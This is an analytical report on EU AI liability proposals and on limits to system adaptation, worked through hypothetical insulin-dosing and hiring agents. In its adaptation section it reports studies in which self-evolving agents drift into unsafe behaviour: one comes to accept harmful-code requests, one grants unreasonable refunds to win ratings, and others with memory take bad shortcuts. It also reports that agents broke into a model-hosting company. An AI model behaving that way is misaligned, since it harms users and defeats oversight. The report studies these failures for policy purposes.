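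Now suppose the agent's logs for that night are missing and nobody saved the version that was running. The pump shows how much insulin the patient received, but not whether the agent or a nurse set the dose.

### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

The European Commission proposed the AI Liability Directive in 2022 to help claimants who sue for fault. The directive would have left each country's definition of fault alone and changed the rules of evidence. Its main tool, in Article 4, was a rebuttable presumption that the defendant's fault had caused the AI system's output. The court would apply it if three conditions were met:

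1. The defendant was at fault because it had breached a duty directly intended to prevent the damage that occurred.
2. It was reasonably likely that this fault had influenced the output.
3. The output had caused the damage.

For providers of high-risk systems, only breaches of certain duties counted: training data quality, transparency (Article 13 of the AI Act), human oversight (Article 14), accuracy and security (Article 15), and immediate correction of a non-compliant system. A deployer could be at fault for failing to use or monitor the system according to its instructions, or for feeding it unsuitable data. A 2024 version from the Council of the EU, updated to match the final AI Act, listed failure to monitor as a separate breach.

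The presumption suits Articles 13 and 14 less well than the list suggests, because it links the fault to the output, while poor oversight usually affects what people do about an output. If the vendor's screen hid the planned dose from the nurses, that would probably breach Article 14, but the presumption would not apply because the hidden information did not influence the agent's choice. A court could avoid this result by counting a dose as an output only once the pump delivers it, though the proposal contains no such rule.

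If the logs are complete, the patient loses because he can't show a breach. Even if he could, the logs might weaken his case. Under Article 4(4), the presumption does not apply if the defendant shows that the claimant can reasonably obtain enough evidence and expertise to prove the causal link, and a recital gives the AI Act's logging duties as an example. The patient could fairly reply that these logs do not reveal the cause. But the vendor could also use them to rebut the presumption. If the breach concerned flawed training data, for example, the vendor could retrain the model on better data, replay the night from the logs and show that dangerous doses were just as common.

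The patient is worse off if the logs are missing. The list does not include the duty to build in logging (Article 12 of the AI Act), so a vendor's failure to log would not count as the required fault. A court could presume a breach if a defendant disobeyed an order to disclose or preserve evidence "at its disposal", but that would not cover a log that never existed. The patient also could not prove that the agent set the dose. A vendor that recorded nothing would therefore have risked a fine under the AI Act but little liability in court.

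*Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability* (Bertolini, 2025), a study for the European Parliament's legal affairs committee, criticises the directive for offering claimants a limited procedural benefit in return for complex legal assessments. Bertolini thinks courts would soon have turned to other rules. The insulin case supports the criticism of the directive.

### Making missing logs count against the company

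An earlier proposal deals with missing logs much better. It comes from *Liability for Artificial Intelligence and Other Emerging Digital Technologies* (2019), a report by independent experts whom the Commission appointed to its Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies. Producers would have to build in logging if the information is typically essential for finding out whether a risk of the technology caused harm, and if logging is proportionate to its cost and its effects on other people's rights. If the information is missing, or the victim cannot get reasonable access to it, the court would presume whatever the information would have served to prove. The defendant could rebut this presumption.

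In the insulin case, the court would presume that the agent set the dose. How much more it would presume depends on what the log could have proved. A complete record would have let an expert test how often the agent made dangerous choices, so the patient can reasonably ask the court to presume a defect too. The record would not have shown why the model chose this dose, but the patient doesn't need to know that. The vendor could try to rebut the presumption with its regular test results, but this would be difficult without the version that was running.

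The presumption applies even against a company that was not responsible for the gap. If the hospital has to pay because the vendor never built in logging, the Expert Group would let it recover the money from the vendor.

The presumption does not help the patient when the logs are complete, so he might lose a case he would have won if they were missing. This is defensible because an expert can search the logs for a mistake only if they exist, and the company could have kept them at modest cost. The revised Product Liability Directive already adopts part of this idea by presuming a defect where a product lacks legally required logging.

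The Expert Group proposed another rule that might help the patient when the logs are complete. A hospital that uses a machine in place of a human helper would be liable for the machine as it would be for the helper. Since a careful nurse would have given less insulin, the patient could win without explaining the agent's choice. Once machines outperform people, however, the standard becomes the performance of comparable technology, and the hospital could argue that no available system does better. The outcome then depends on whether a court judges the single dose or the agent's whole record. The comparison with a nurse favours the patient, because a nurse with an excellent record is still liable for one careless dose.

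### Strict liability for the operator

On 20 October 2020 the European Parliament asked the Commission to propose a regulation that would make operators of high-risk AI systems liable without fault. The operator is whoever controls a risk connected with the system and benefits from its use. As Bertolini summarises the draft, force majeure was the only defence, so an operator could not avoid liability by proving that it had been careful or that the system had acted autonomously. Operators would need insurance, and the draft capped compensation at €2 million for death or injury and €1 million for damage to property or serious immaterial harm that leads to economic loss. For other AI systems, the operator would be liable unless it proved that it had taken proper care.

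With complete logs, the patient would have to prove only that the agent's dose injured him. If the regulation's list of high-risk systems included such pumps, the hospital would pay €2 million, and he would need another claim for the remaining €1 million. The vendor might be jointly liable as a "backend" operator, a company that continuously defines a system's features and supports it. But the draft excluded backend operators already covered by product liability law.

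The Expert Group had been more cautious. It recommended strict liability mainly for machines that move in public spaces, such as vehicles and drones. It doubted that strict liability suited stationary surgical robots, since patients already have contractual protection, and it would probably have had the same doubt about insulin pumps.

Bertolini supports strict liability but opposes making several operators jointly liable, as the 2020 draft does. Joint liability works when two hunters fire carelessly and nobody knows whose bullet hit the victim, because both did the same wrongful thing. Accidents involving AI are more like a death in the woods that a bullet, a wolf or a falling branch might have caused. Each possible cause leads to a different defendant or to none, so making all the defendants jointly liable presupposes knowledge of the cause, which nobody has. Bertolini would therefore let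 the victim sue one party, normally the last company that used the system to serve him. The hospital would pay the full €3 million and could then seek a share from the vendor.

Bertolini also argues that strict liability would make presumptions and disclosure duties largely redundant. This is right when the logs are complete, but when they are missing, the patient still has to show that the AI system was involved. In this case, the hospital might be liable whether a nurse or the AI system set the dose, because it also answers for its nurses' careless mistakes. But if the alternative explanation were a sudden worsening of the patient's illness, he could lose. Strict liability for operators therefore needs to be combined with the missing-log presumption.

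### Functional equivalence

Mukherjee and Chang propose a rule they call functional equivalence. Their rule would treat human and machine contributions alike where reasonable record-keeping cannot separate them. Liability would then depend on who controlled the risk beforehand, through decisions about design and use. In safety-critical fields, this may mean strict liability for developers and wider liability for the organisations that deploy their systems. Companies that can show good risk assessment, testing, monitoring and oversight would pay less. For widespread, smaller harms, no-fault funds would compensate people without requiring proof of what caused a particular loss.

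With complete logs, the vendor and the hospital would both be liable, because the vendor designed the agent and the hospital chose to let it set doses. Both have good records and would ask for a reduction in damages. Mukherjee and Chang do not say how large it should be, but if a court reduced the award by 30%, the patient would bear €900,000 himself. That is hard to justify, because he controlled none of the risk. Under a better version, he would receive full compensation, and whichever of the two was more careful could recover more from the other.

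Because the logs are missing, he would not need to prove whether the agent or a nurse set the dose. The companies should also lose most of their reduction, because they cannot show how they monitored the agent that night. This is an inference, since Mukherjee and Chang state a record-keeping condition only for copyright.

The funds Mukherjee and Chang propose suit the rejected job applicant better than the insulin patient. Suppose employers use AI to rank two million applications a year and a fund pays 1,000 people €1,000 each. A levy of 50 cents per application would cover the awards, though not the administration. The fund would still need a rule about who qualifies. The US vaccine injury programme, which they take as their model, uses a table of injuries that are presumed to be caused by a vaccine if they appear within a set time. Nobody has an equivalent table for unfair rankings. A flat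 levy would also charge careful and careless employers the same, so the amount should depend on test results. The Expert Group, by contrast, wanted compensation funds to pay victims who have a valid claim against someone who cannot pay.

### Making the AI system itself liable

In 2017 the European Parliament asked the Commission to consider a legal status for robots, possibly as "electronic persons". The Expert Group rejected the idea for liability purposes because a person or company can almost always be held responsible for the harm, and a liable machine would need money to pay compensation. Someone would have to insure a self-driving car, for example, or give it assets. If that money fell short, victims would seek compensation from the people who profit from the car. Even if it were enough, the new status would change little. The insulin patient would gain only another defendant, funded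 by the vendor or the hospital.

### The results side by side

| Rule | What the patient must prove | Who pays with complete logs | Who pays with the logs missing | Conduct rewarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Liability Directive | A relevant breach, its likely influence on the output, and harm from the output | Nobody, unless he finds a breach | Probably nobody | Complying with the listed duties |
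| Missing-log presumption | That a necessary log is missing or inaccessible | Nobody under this rule alone | The vendor or the hospital | Keeping logs and sharing them |
| Operator liability, 2020 draft | Harm from the agent's operation | The hospital, up to €2 million | The hospital, if he can prove that the agent set the dose | Preventing injuries by any means |
| Operator liability, Bertolini | Harm from the agent's operation | The hospital, in full | As in the 2020 draft, but in full | Preventing injuries by any means |
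| Functional equivalence | Harm from a process the companies controlled | The vendor and the hospital, with a reduction | The vendor and the hospital, probably with little reduction | Testing, monitoring and oversight |

### Over-deterrence and insurance

Strict liability could discourage hospitals from using a safer system. Suppose a group of hospitals treats patients for 120,000 nights a year, and one dangerous dose in 60 causes lasting injury costing €1 million on average. The agent would injure four patients a year, and nurses dosing manually would injure ten. If the hospitals must pay for every injury the agent causes, they would pay €4 million a year. If patients can prove fault in only three of the ten injuries caused by nurses, the hospitals would pay €3 million. Manual dosing would then save them €1 million a year, even though it would injure six more patients.

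The usual reply is that strict liability gives operators a reason to prevent harm because they must pay for it. This is true when a hospital is choosing between two AI systems. When it is choosing between an AI system and a person, this works only if the hospital also pays for most human mistakes. A legislature could apply strict liability to the activity itself, in this case insulin dosing, whether automated or manual. That would fit the Expert Group's principle that comparable risks deserve similar rules, but it would extend strict liability far beyond AI.

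Bertolini's narrower concern is over-deterrence. If every company connected with a system is liable for all its accidents, each has to insure against all of them, including those it cannot prevent. Making one operator liable avoids this duplication.

Bertolini also argues that predictable liability is easier to insure. In the hospitals' case, the expected cost of €4 million comes to about €33 per patient-night, before the insurer's expenses and profit. An insurer can price that if the agent stays roughly the same, but for an adaptive system, last year's claims are less useful for predicting next year's. Many losses may also occur at once. If a bad update injures one patient in each of 100 hospitals and each award reaches Parliament's €2 million cap, the insurers owe €200 million.

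The 2020 draft also applied the cap to the combined compensation for everyone injured by the same operation of the same system. If a court treated the update as one operation, the 100 patients would share €2 million, or €20,000 each. This would make the risk insurable mainly by leaving the patients uncompensated. A higher limit for each event, with a fund to cover losses above it, would be fairer. An insurer could also require saved versions and regular tests as conditions of cover.

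### Paper compliance

Any rule that rewards good process gives companies a reason to produce documents, even if their practice doesn't improve. A hospital might adopt an excellent oversight policy and still give one nurse 80 pumps to watch. This problem applies to the AI Liability Directive, which would have required courts to consider a provider's risk management when deciding whether it had breached its duties, and to functional equivalence, which would reduce what a company pays.

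Mukherjee and Chang can reply that they want diligent oversight, and that a policy nobody follows is not diligent. But a judge can review the documents more easily than what happened on the night shift. Courts should therefore grant a reduction only for results that are hard to fake, such as how many planted dosing errors the nurses caught.

Strict operator liability avoids the problem because paperwork does not reduce what the operator owes. The missing-log presumption is more vulnerable, since a company could avoid the presumption by recording everything in a form nobody can use. The Expert Group partly anticipated this by requiring reasonable access to the data and by letting courts consider how comprehensible the data are when easing the burden of proving causation.

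### Whether an American proposal fits civil codes

Mukherjee and Chang leave open how civil-law countries will reconcile fluid agency with Articles 13 and 14. Part of the problem they describe is less serious in Europe because some civil codes already make custodians liable without fault or reverse the burden of proof.

The proposed strict liability is familiar to civil lawyers. Germany and France already have special liability regimes for road accidents, and France has a public fund for serious medical accidents that are nobody's fault, so the insulin patient might receive some compensation there today. But German courts generally leave it to the legislature to create new forms of strict liability, so a judge could not simply adopt functional equivalence, however persuasive the argument.

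Reducing damages for companies with good processes fits German and French law less well. Both generally compensate a proven loss in full, and they reduce an award because of the victim's conduct much more readily than because the defendant was careful. German statutes cap some strict liability, so a legislature could set a lower cap for companies with good processes, but the patient would still bear the difference. Applying the reduction only when the loss is divided between the companies would leave the patient's compensation unchanged, and civil-law courts already divide losses among several liable parties.

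### The European Parliament's split in October 2026

Bodies within the European Parliament disagreed about the AI Liability Directive before the Commission withdrew it. Agence Europe's *AI liability directive should be extended and include strict liability* reports that Parliament's research service recommended a wider directive in September 2024. The internal market committee called for the directive to be rejected as redundant in May 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Parliament's Committee on Internal Market and Consumer Protection adopted opinion*.

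The dispute returned in a debate on global AI rules on 22 October 2026. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that the Socialist Alex Agius Saliba called the withdrawal a big mistake and asked the Commission to bring the directive back. Kim van Sparrentak, a Green, wanted a liability act that also covers the testing and development of AI. She compared AI to a phone charger that explodes at home, for which the manufacturer has to pay.

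Arba Kokalari, a centre-right member who helped lead Parliament's work on the Digital Omnibus on AI, answered that the AI Act already provides a full set of rules. She also argued that European developers are falling behind American and Chinese competitors (Soares, 2026, *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad*). Jozef Síkela, speaking on the Commission's behalf, said that the Commission had supported the directive but that national governments were very reluctant and no agreement was in sight. He added that the AI Act and the revised Product Liability Directive cover certain aspects of liability.

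The charger is a weak example, because the revised Product Liability Directive treats software and chargers alike from 9 December. Van Sparrentak's point about testing is stronger, since that directive covers only products that have reached the market or entered service. Stanciuc notes that OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in the summer of 2026. Kokalari's appeal to the AI Act does not answer the objection by the Socialist Brando Benifei, in an interview quoted by Soares, that fines punish companies without compensating victims. The best argument for waiting is that no court has yet applied the revised product rules, so nobody knows how large the remaining gap is.

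The division does not exactly follow party lines. Axel Voss, a German conservative, proposed an international inspection regime with liability requirements. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, an AI governance non-profit, names Voss among the members who see gaps in the current law.

Bringing back the 2022 text would not help the insulin patient. Bertolini thinks keeping it unchanged would be even worse than withdrawing it, because it would make a better rule harder to adopt. He prefers strict liability for high-risk systems or, failing that, a fault rule specific to them. The governments that resisted the directive might resist strict liability too. Bertolini replies that the directive interfered with every country's general fault rules, while a separate strict rule for a clearly defined group of systems would not.

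## Deciding how far a system should be allowed to adapt

Liability rules apply once someone has suffered harm. Before release, the vendor can choose how much its system may change, and that choice largely determines what an expert could later reconstruct for a court.

There are four main designs. A frozen system keeps the same model, settings and memory until the vendor withdraws it. A replaced system is also frozen, but the vendor periodically swaps in a new, tested version. A system with limited learning changes while people use it, within a range the vendor assessed beforehand. The hiring agent works this way, because recruiters' ratings immediately change its rankings. An open-ended system can add to its memory, find new tools and keep learning without a fixed limit.

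| Design | What only it can do | What the vendor tests again, and when | How an overseer notices a bad change | How a claimant proves a case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | Treat everyone the same way for years | Accuracy, at regular intervals | Inputs go missing or accuracy falls | Runs her case on the same version, even years later |
| Replaced | Bring in a much better model without trying it on the public first | Everything, before each release | Compares results before and after a known date | Runs her case on the old and new versions |
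| Limited learning | Adjust to one customer within days, in ways the vendor has assessed | The edges of the range before release, then every copy at set intervals | A test result crosses a limit | Has an expert rebuild that day's copy; a result outside the limits is strong evidence |
| Open-ended | Take on tasks and tools nobody foresaw | Every new tool and kind of task, ideally before use | Often only when harm occurs | Relies mainly on legal presumptions, because there may be no version to run |

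Under *PRIME 2.0*, a checklist for AI in heart imaging, developers should repeat every pre-release test whenever they refine a model, because improving one aspect can make another worse. These are the vendor's own tests, and the AI Act requires a new conformity assessment only after a substantial modification.

Even a frozen system needs security fixes, and if it runs on another company's model, it can stay frozen only while that company keeps the version available. At the other end of the range, an open-ended system used for recruitment would probably fail the Act's requirements from December 2027, for the reasons Nannini and colleagues give about undetected drift.

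### What freezing costs

A frozen system can get worse because its surroundings change. Kopanitsa (2026), in *Validation is not enough*, followed four AI systems at a large healthcare organisation for 18 to 24 months. Their models, inputs and alarm thresholds stayed the same. Ranking accuracy in the table is the chance that a system gives a higher score to a patient who turns out to have the condition or outcome than to one who does not, so 50% is no better than guessing. The calibration slope shows whether the predicted risks are realistic. It should be 1, and a lower figure means the predictions are too extreme.

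| What the system predicts | Ranking accuracy before release | After month six | Calibration slope before release | After month six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deterioration on the ward | 82% | 78% | 1.01 | 0.71 |
| Sepsis | 80% | 75% | 0.99 | 0.69 |
| Diagnosis, from laboratory data | 84% | 82% | 1.02 | 0.85 |
| Poor outcome, from scans | 86% | 79% | 1.03 | 0.89 |

During the first six months, the deterioration and sepsis systems each lost only one point of ranking accuracy, but their calibration slopes had already fallen to 0.88 and 0.86. A hospital that checked only ranking accuracy would have missed the decline in calibration, even though an alarm that sounds at a set risk level depends on accurate risk estimates.

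The decline was associated more with missing and late data than with changes in the patients. If a laboratory starts reporting results later, the hospital may be better off repairing the data feed than retraining the model. Missing data can also be detected immediately, whereas confirmed diagnoses took up to eight weeks to arrive.

The study does not show that learning would have prevented the decline, because Kopanitsa excluded retrained systems. Part of the decline may even reflect success, because when doctors act on a warning and the patient recovers, the records make the warning look false. *Moving beyond the benchmarks* cites a simulation with 130,000 intensive-care admissions in which a model's influence on treatment made its predictions less valid. It also cites a study of four models over 2.5 years and 1.83 million records, in which the decline was most noticeable at one year.

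Vela and colleagues found that performance fell in 91% of 128 combinations of models and data sets. *High Time for Pathology AI* warns against reading this often-quoted figure as the share of medical tools that will get worse, and describes decline as a risk that may not occur. It recommends retraining only after someone has found the cause of the decline.

### What continued learning adds, and how it fails

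*Hiring as Exploration* (Li, Raymond and Bergman, 2024) provides the closest evidence on recruitment. It compares two models for choosing whom to interview, using applications to a large American company for jobs in consulting, financial analysis and data science. One model picked the applicants with the highest predicted chance of being hired. The other gave extra credit to applicants whose chances were uncertain, so that the results could improve its later predictions. Both models updated themselves over about 18 months.

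| Who chooses | Share of those chosen whom the company would hire (estimate) | Black or Hispanic share of those chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Human recruiters | 10% | 9.4% |
| Model that picks the best prediction | 32% | 4.2% |
| Model that also explores | 27% | 24.3% |

Neither model was frozen, so these figures do not show what learning added. Li and colleagues saw no evidence that either model learned during the 18 months, which they attributed to limited data. They then simulated a large change by raising the quality of one group of applicants until the company would have hired all of them. The exploring model soon detected the change. The other model took much longer because it rarely chose anyone from that group and so had few results to learn from.

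The hiring agent has the same weakness, because recruiters mostly rate people it has shortlisted. The vendor can correct this without live learning. Each month, recruiters could read some applications that the agent is unsure about, and the vendor could use their judgments in the next version. A European vendor should also leave out race, ethnicity and sex, which the exploring model used. Without them, the Black and Hispanic share fell to 14%, still above the recruiters' figure.

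Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, tested agents that change their own model, memory, tools or way of working. One coding agent refused 99.4% of requests for harmful code at first, but 54.4% after three rounds of storing lessons from past tasks. The lessons came from ordinary software work, and nobody had tried to corrupt the agent.

The same researchers simulated a customer-service agent for 100 rounds. Its behaviour was stable until round 60, when it suddenly became much less safe. Shortly before, it had received a high rating after granting an unreasonable refund, and it concluded that refunds please customers. The evidence is weak, because the researchers asked the agent only ten test questions every ten rounds. But if one rating can have such an effect, the hiring agent could pass its monthly test and go wrong the next day. The decline in safety was more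 gradual in agents that retrained their own models.

Newer models have since overtaken the 2025 models that Shao and colleagues used, so the percentages may no longer hold. The way the service agent failed is still relevant, because the hiring agent also learns from ratings that may reward the wrong thing.

Good results from live learning are scarce even in medicine. *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI*, a review of earlier reviews, reports that the evidence for automated retraining came largely from past, simulated or synthetic data.

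*AEGIS* (Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues, 2026) presents a scheme to control such retraining and tests it on a sepsis model. Doubling the training data raised the share of sepsis cases the model caught from 72% to 75%. After each retraining, the scheme determines separately whether the new version can be released and whether the current one is still safe. When the researchers fed it corrupted data, the new version caught only 43% of cases. The scheme rejected that version and also raised an alarm about the current one, which did badly on the same data.

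It also approved a version whose false-alarm rate was 14.4%, up from 6.7% at the start, because the limits focused on missed cases. Those limits were illustrative, but a real change plan could easily have the same gap. If a hiring vendor sets a limit for CV gaps but none for age, the agent can get worse on age without breaching any limit.

The scheme could reliably tell one hospital's patients from another's with batches of about 500, and gave no false alarms, but the retailer receives only 400 applications a month. The method also detects only changes in the inputs. It would miss a change in what the same CV indicates about an applicant, for instance because applicants had started using AI to write their CVs.

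### Change plans for medical devices

The medical device field has the most experience of approving changes in advance. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can authorise a "predetermined change control plan" together with the device. In the plan, the manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make, how it will make and test them, and what effects it expects. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*, the manufacturer can then change an approved device without a further application if the change follows the plan and the device remains safe and effective.

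*Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* notes that such a plan does not give blanket permission for autonomous learning, new uses or unrestricted replacement of the model. Afdideh and colleagues note that marketed devices generally stay locked between updates. The American plans therefore mostly support designs in which updates replace a locked model, and they offer little evidence on whether live learning is safe.

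Fibresolve, software that helps to diagnose a form of lung scarring, has been through such an update. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System for the Non-Invasive Diagnosis* reports that the new version had to meet the original's targets for detecting and ruling out the disease. The developers also tested it on patients whose data they had not used in training, and checked that it did no worse than the old version for particular groups. A vendor of hiring software could follow all of these steps.

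Few manufacturers use predetermined change control plans. Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues (2026) examined 794 AI devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025 in *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans*. Only 43 of the devices (5.4%) had a plan, as Eglovitch (2026) reports in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*. Of those plans, 74% described how the manufacturer would tell users about changes, most often through the labelling or instructions. Dabek and colleagues could not identify why so few manufacturers use the plans. The FDA issued its final guidance only in December 2024 and a further version in August 2025, so the count may rise.

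The EU has no equivalent for medical devices yet. According to *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act*, the Medical Devices Regulation has no concept matching the AI Act's substantial modification. It leaves changes mainly to the manufacturer's quality system and the notified body, the private organisation that certifies the device. A manufacturer could therefore pre-determine a change under Article 43(4) of the AI Act and still have to wait for its notified body.

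A reform the Commission proposed in December 2025 would bring the two closer. According to Baker McKenzie's *The EU's 2025 proposal to simplify the medical and in vitro diagnostic* (2025), notified bodies would sort changes into those that need no prior notification, those that need no prior approval, and those that must wait for approval. Where appropriate, they would agree a change plan with the manufacturer. The firm expects a delay even after adoption, because notified bodies would first have to rewrite their procedures and contracts. The proposal is not yet law. The Brussels Times' *EU takes major step on medical device rules, shifting recertification focus* (2026) reports that member states' governments agreed their position in December, but the European Parliament had not yet adopted its own.

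### Limits that cost little

Accountability depends mostly on whether a saved version of the system exists and whether someone tested that version before it affected people. Several limits on adaptation secure both and reduce the system's usefulness only slightly, so the trade-off is smaller than it looks when the only options considered are a frozen system and one that learns freely.

An agent can often do its job just as well with fewer tools. The hiring agent does not need email or a web browser to rank CVs, and ordinary software can send the letters after a recruiter approves them. Letting an agent choose its own tools is also risky. Shao and colleagues gave agents software projects with malicious code hidden inside, and the best agent refused only 7.3% of them. When explicitly told to check for danger, it refused 69%. A fixed list of tools that people have checked is safer than letting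 the agent choose, even with that instruction.

Resettable memory has a bigger drawback, because a reset also deletes useful lessons. The retailer can keep those it wants by writing them into the job description, where anyone can read them. In 40 cases that Shao and colleagues wrote to tempt agents into bad shortcuts, agents without memory behaved safely every time. Agents with memory went wrong in 72% of cases on average. Telling them in the prompt to treat their memories only as a reference lowered that to 51%, so clearing the memory is much more effective than a warning.

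Staged release takes longer but exposes fewer people to a bad update. If the vendor has 50 customers with 400 applicants a month each, a bad update released to all of them affects 20,000 people in the first month. If it is released to five customers first, it affects 2,000. With the same staging, the other 45 customers wait a month for a good update.

Other limits make a system less useful. A fraud detector that is updated only every six months will miss fraud methods that appear between updates, and a research agent without web access can't do much research. Requiring a model simple enough that people can follow each calculation may also make it much less accurate on free text such as CVs. The vendor has to measure these losses for the task in question.

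### Sandboxes and real-world tests

The AI Act offers two ways to do that before a system goes on the market. Under Article 57, each member state must provide at least one regulatory sandbox, alone or jointly with other member states. In a sandbox, a provider develops and tests a system for a limited time under a plan agreed with the authority, which gives guidance and can stop the testing if serious risks appear. The provider remains liable for harm to others, but the authority imposes no fines under the Act if the provider keeps to the plan and follows the guidance in good faith. At the end, the provider receives a report that it can use in its conformity assessment.

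Article 60 lets providers test Annex III systems in real conditions outside a sandbox. The market surveillance authority must approve the test plan, and the test may last six months, extendable once by up to six more. Participants normally have to give informed consent and can withdraw at any time. In a recruitment test, applicants who refuse therefore need an equally good route to the job, such as having a recruiter read their files. It must also be possible to reverse or disregard the system's output.

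The hiring vendor could use such a test to compare limited learning with a frozen version. The retailer would assign applicants to one or the other at random, and interviewers who don't know which version chose a candidate would judge whether she is suitable. If each version shortlists 240 people in six months and about half are suitable, the margin of error on the difference is nine percentage points, so the vendor could detect only a very large benefit. Pooling results from ten similar retailers would reduce the margin to about three points. The vendor should also run its fictitious applications on every learning copy to check whether results have worsened for particular groups.

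### Choosing a design for the hiring agent

The vendor and the retailer can settle the choice in four steps:

1. **Severity and reversibility.** If a bad change could cause death or serious injury, or the company could not undo the result, no change should reach people untested. This leaves the frozen and replaced designs.
2. **Data.** The same applies if tests would not reveal a harmful change before it had affected more people than the company could go back and help.
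3. **Cost of reassessment.** For the designs that remain, compare the yearly cost of testing with the measured benefit of adaptation.
4. **Insurance.** Ask the insurer to confirm in writing that it covers the chosen design. If it refuses, the company must be able to pay claims itself or choose a narrower design.

A wrongful rejection is less severe than an insulin overdose, and a recruiter can reverse it until someone fills the job. But most rejected applicants never learn that something went wrong, so the companies cannot rely on complaints to discover mistakes in time. The first step therefore does not rule out limited learning, as long as recruiters find mistakes themselves within weeks.

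The second step does. As calculated earlier, the shortlist rate of a group of 60 applicants could halve in a month without setting off an alarm. Fictitious applications detect much smaller changes, but only for the characteristics the vendor thought to test. If the agent learns from the ratings to mark down people who trained at evening school, there may be no test for that. With live learning, each month's 400 applicants are also assessed by a version that nobody has tested in its current state.

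Cost also favours replacement, though less strongly. Suppose a full test of a release costs €10,000, an automatic test of one customer's copy costs €100, and the vendor releases two new versions a year to its 50 customers. With replacement, the vendor tests each copy twice a year and pays €30,000 a year in all, or €600 per customer. With limited learning, it tests each copy every month and pays €80,000, or €1,600 per customer. The extra €1,000 would pay for 25 hours of a recruiter's time at €40 an hour, so limited learning would only have to save each customer about two hours a month to pay for itself. Cost alone would not rule it out.

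An insurance policy that covers only injury and property damage is of no use here, because the likely claims are for discrimination and lost income. If the excess, the part of each claim that the retailer pays itself, is €10,000, the policy pays nothing towards a German discrimination award of €7,200, even if 100 applicants each win one and the retailer owes €720,000. Some policies treat all claims with a common cause as one event, with a single excess and a single limit. But nobody may be able to establish whether 100 rejections had a common cause, so the contract should instead define an event as all claims that arise from one saved version of the system.

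The procedure leads to the replaced design, with a new version every six months. The agent stores recruiters' ratings but does not use them until the vendor has built them into the next version and tested it. Recruiters can still adjust the weights within the tested range, and they read a sample of low-ranked and uncertain applications each month. Between releases, the vendor watches for missing data, falling agreement with recruiters and unannounced changes to the underlying model, because even a frozen agent's performance can decline. This design is stricter than the vendor's original change plan, but the added restriction probably does little harm, because what makes a good sales assistant changes slowly.

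Limited learning would become the better choice if recruiters read every file and used the ranking only to decide the order, because a bad rank would then rarely keep anyone from getting the job. Much more data would also strengthen the case for it. For an employer with 40,000 applications a month and the same share of applicants with CV gaps, the smallest drop that triggers the alarm for that group falls from almost 18 percentage points to under two. Even then, a real-world test should first show that learning improves the shortlist enough to matter.

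If accuracy drops noticeably before the six months end, the vendor should release new versions more often. If the retailer wants the agent to reject people without any human review, or the insurer excludes behaviour learned after release, the ratings should not be used in the rankings at all.
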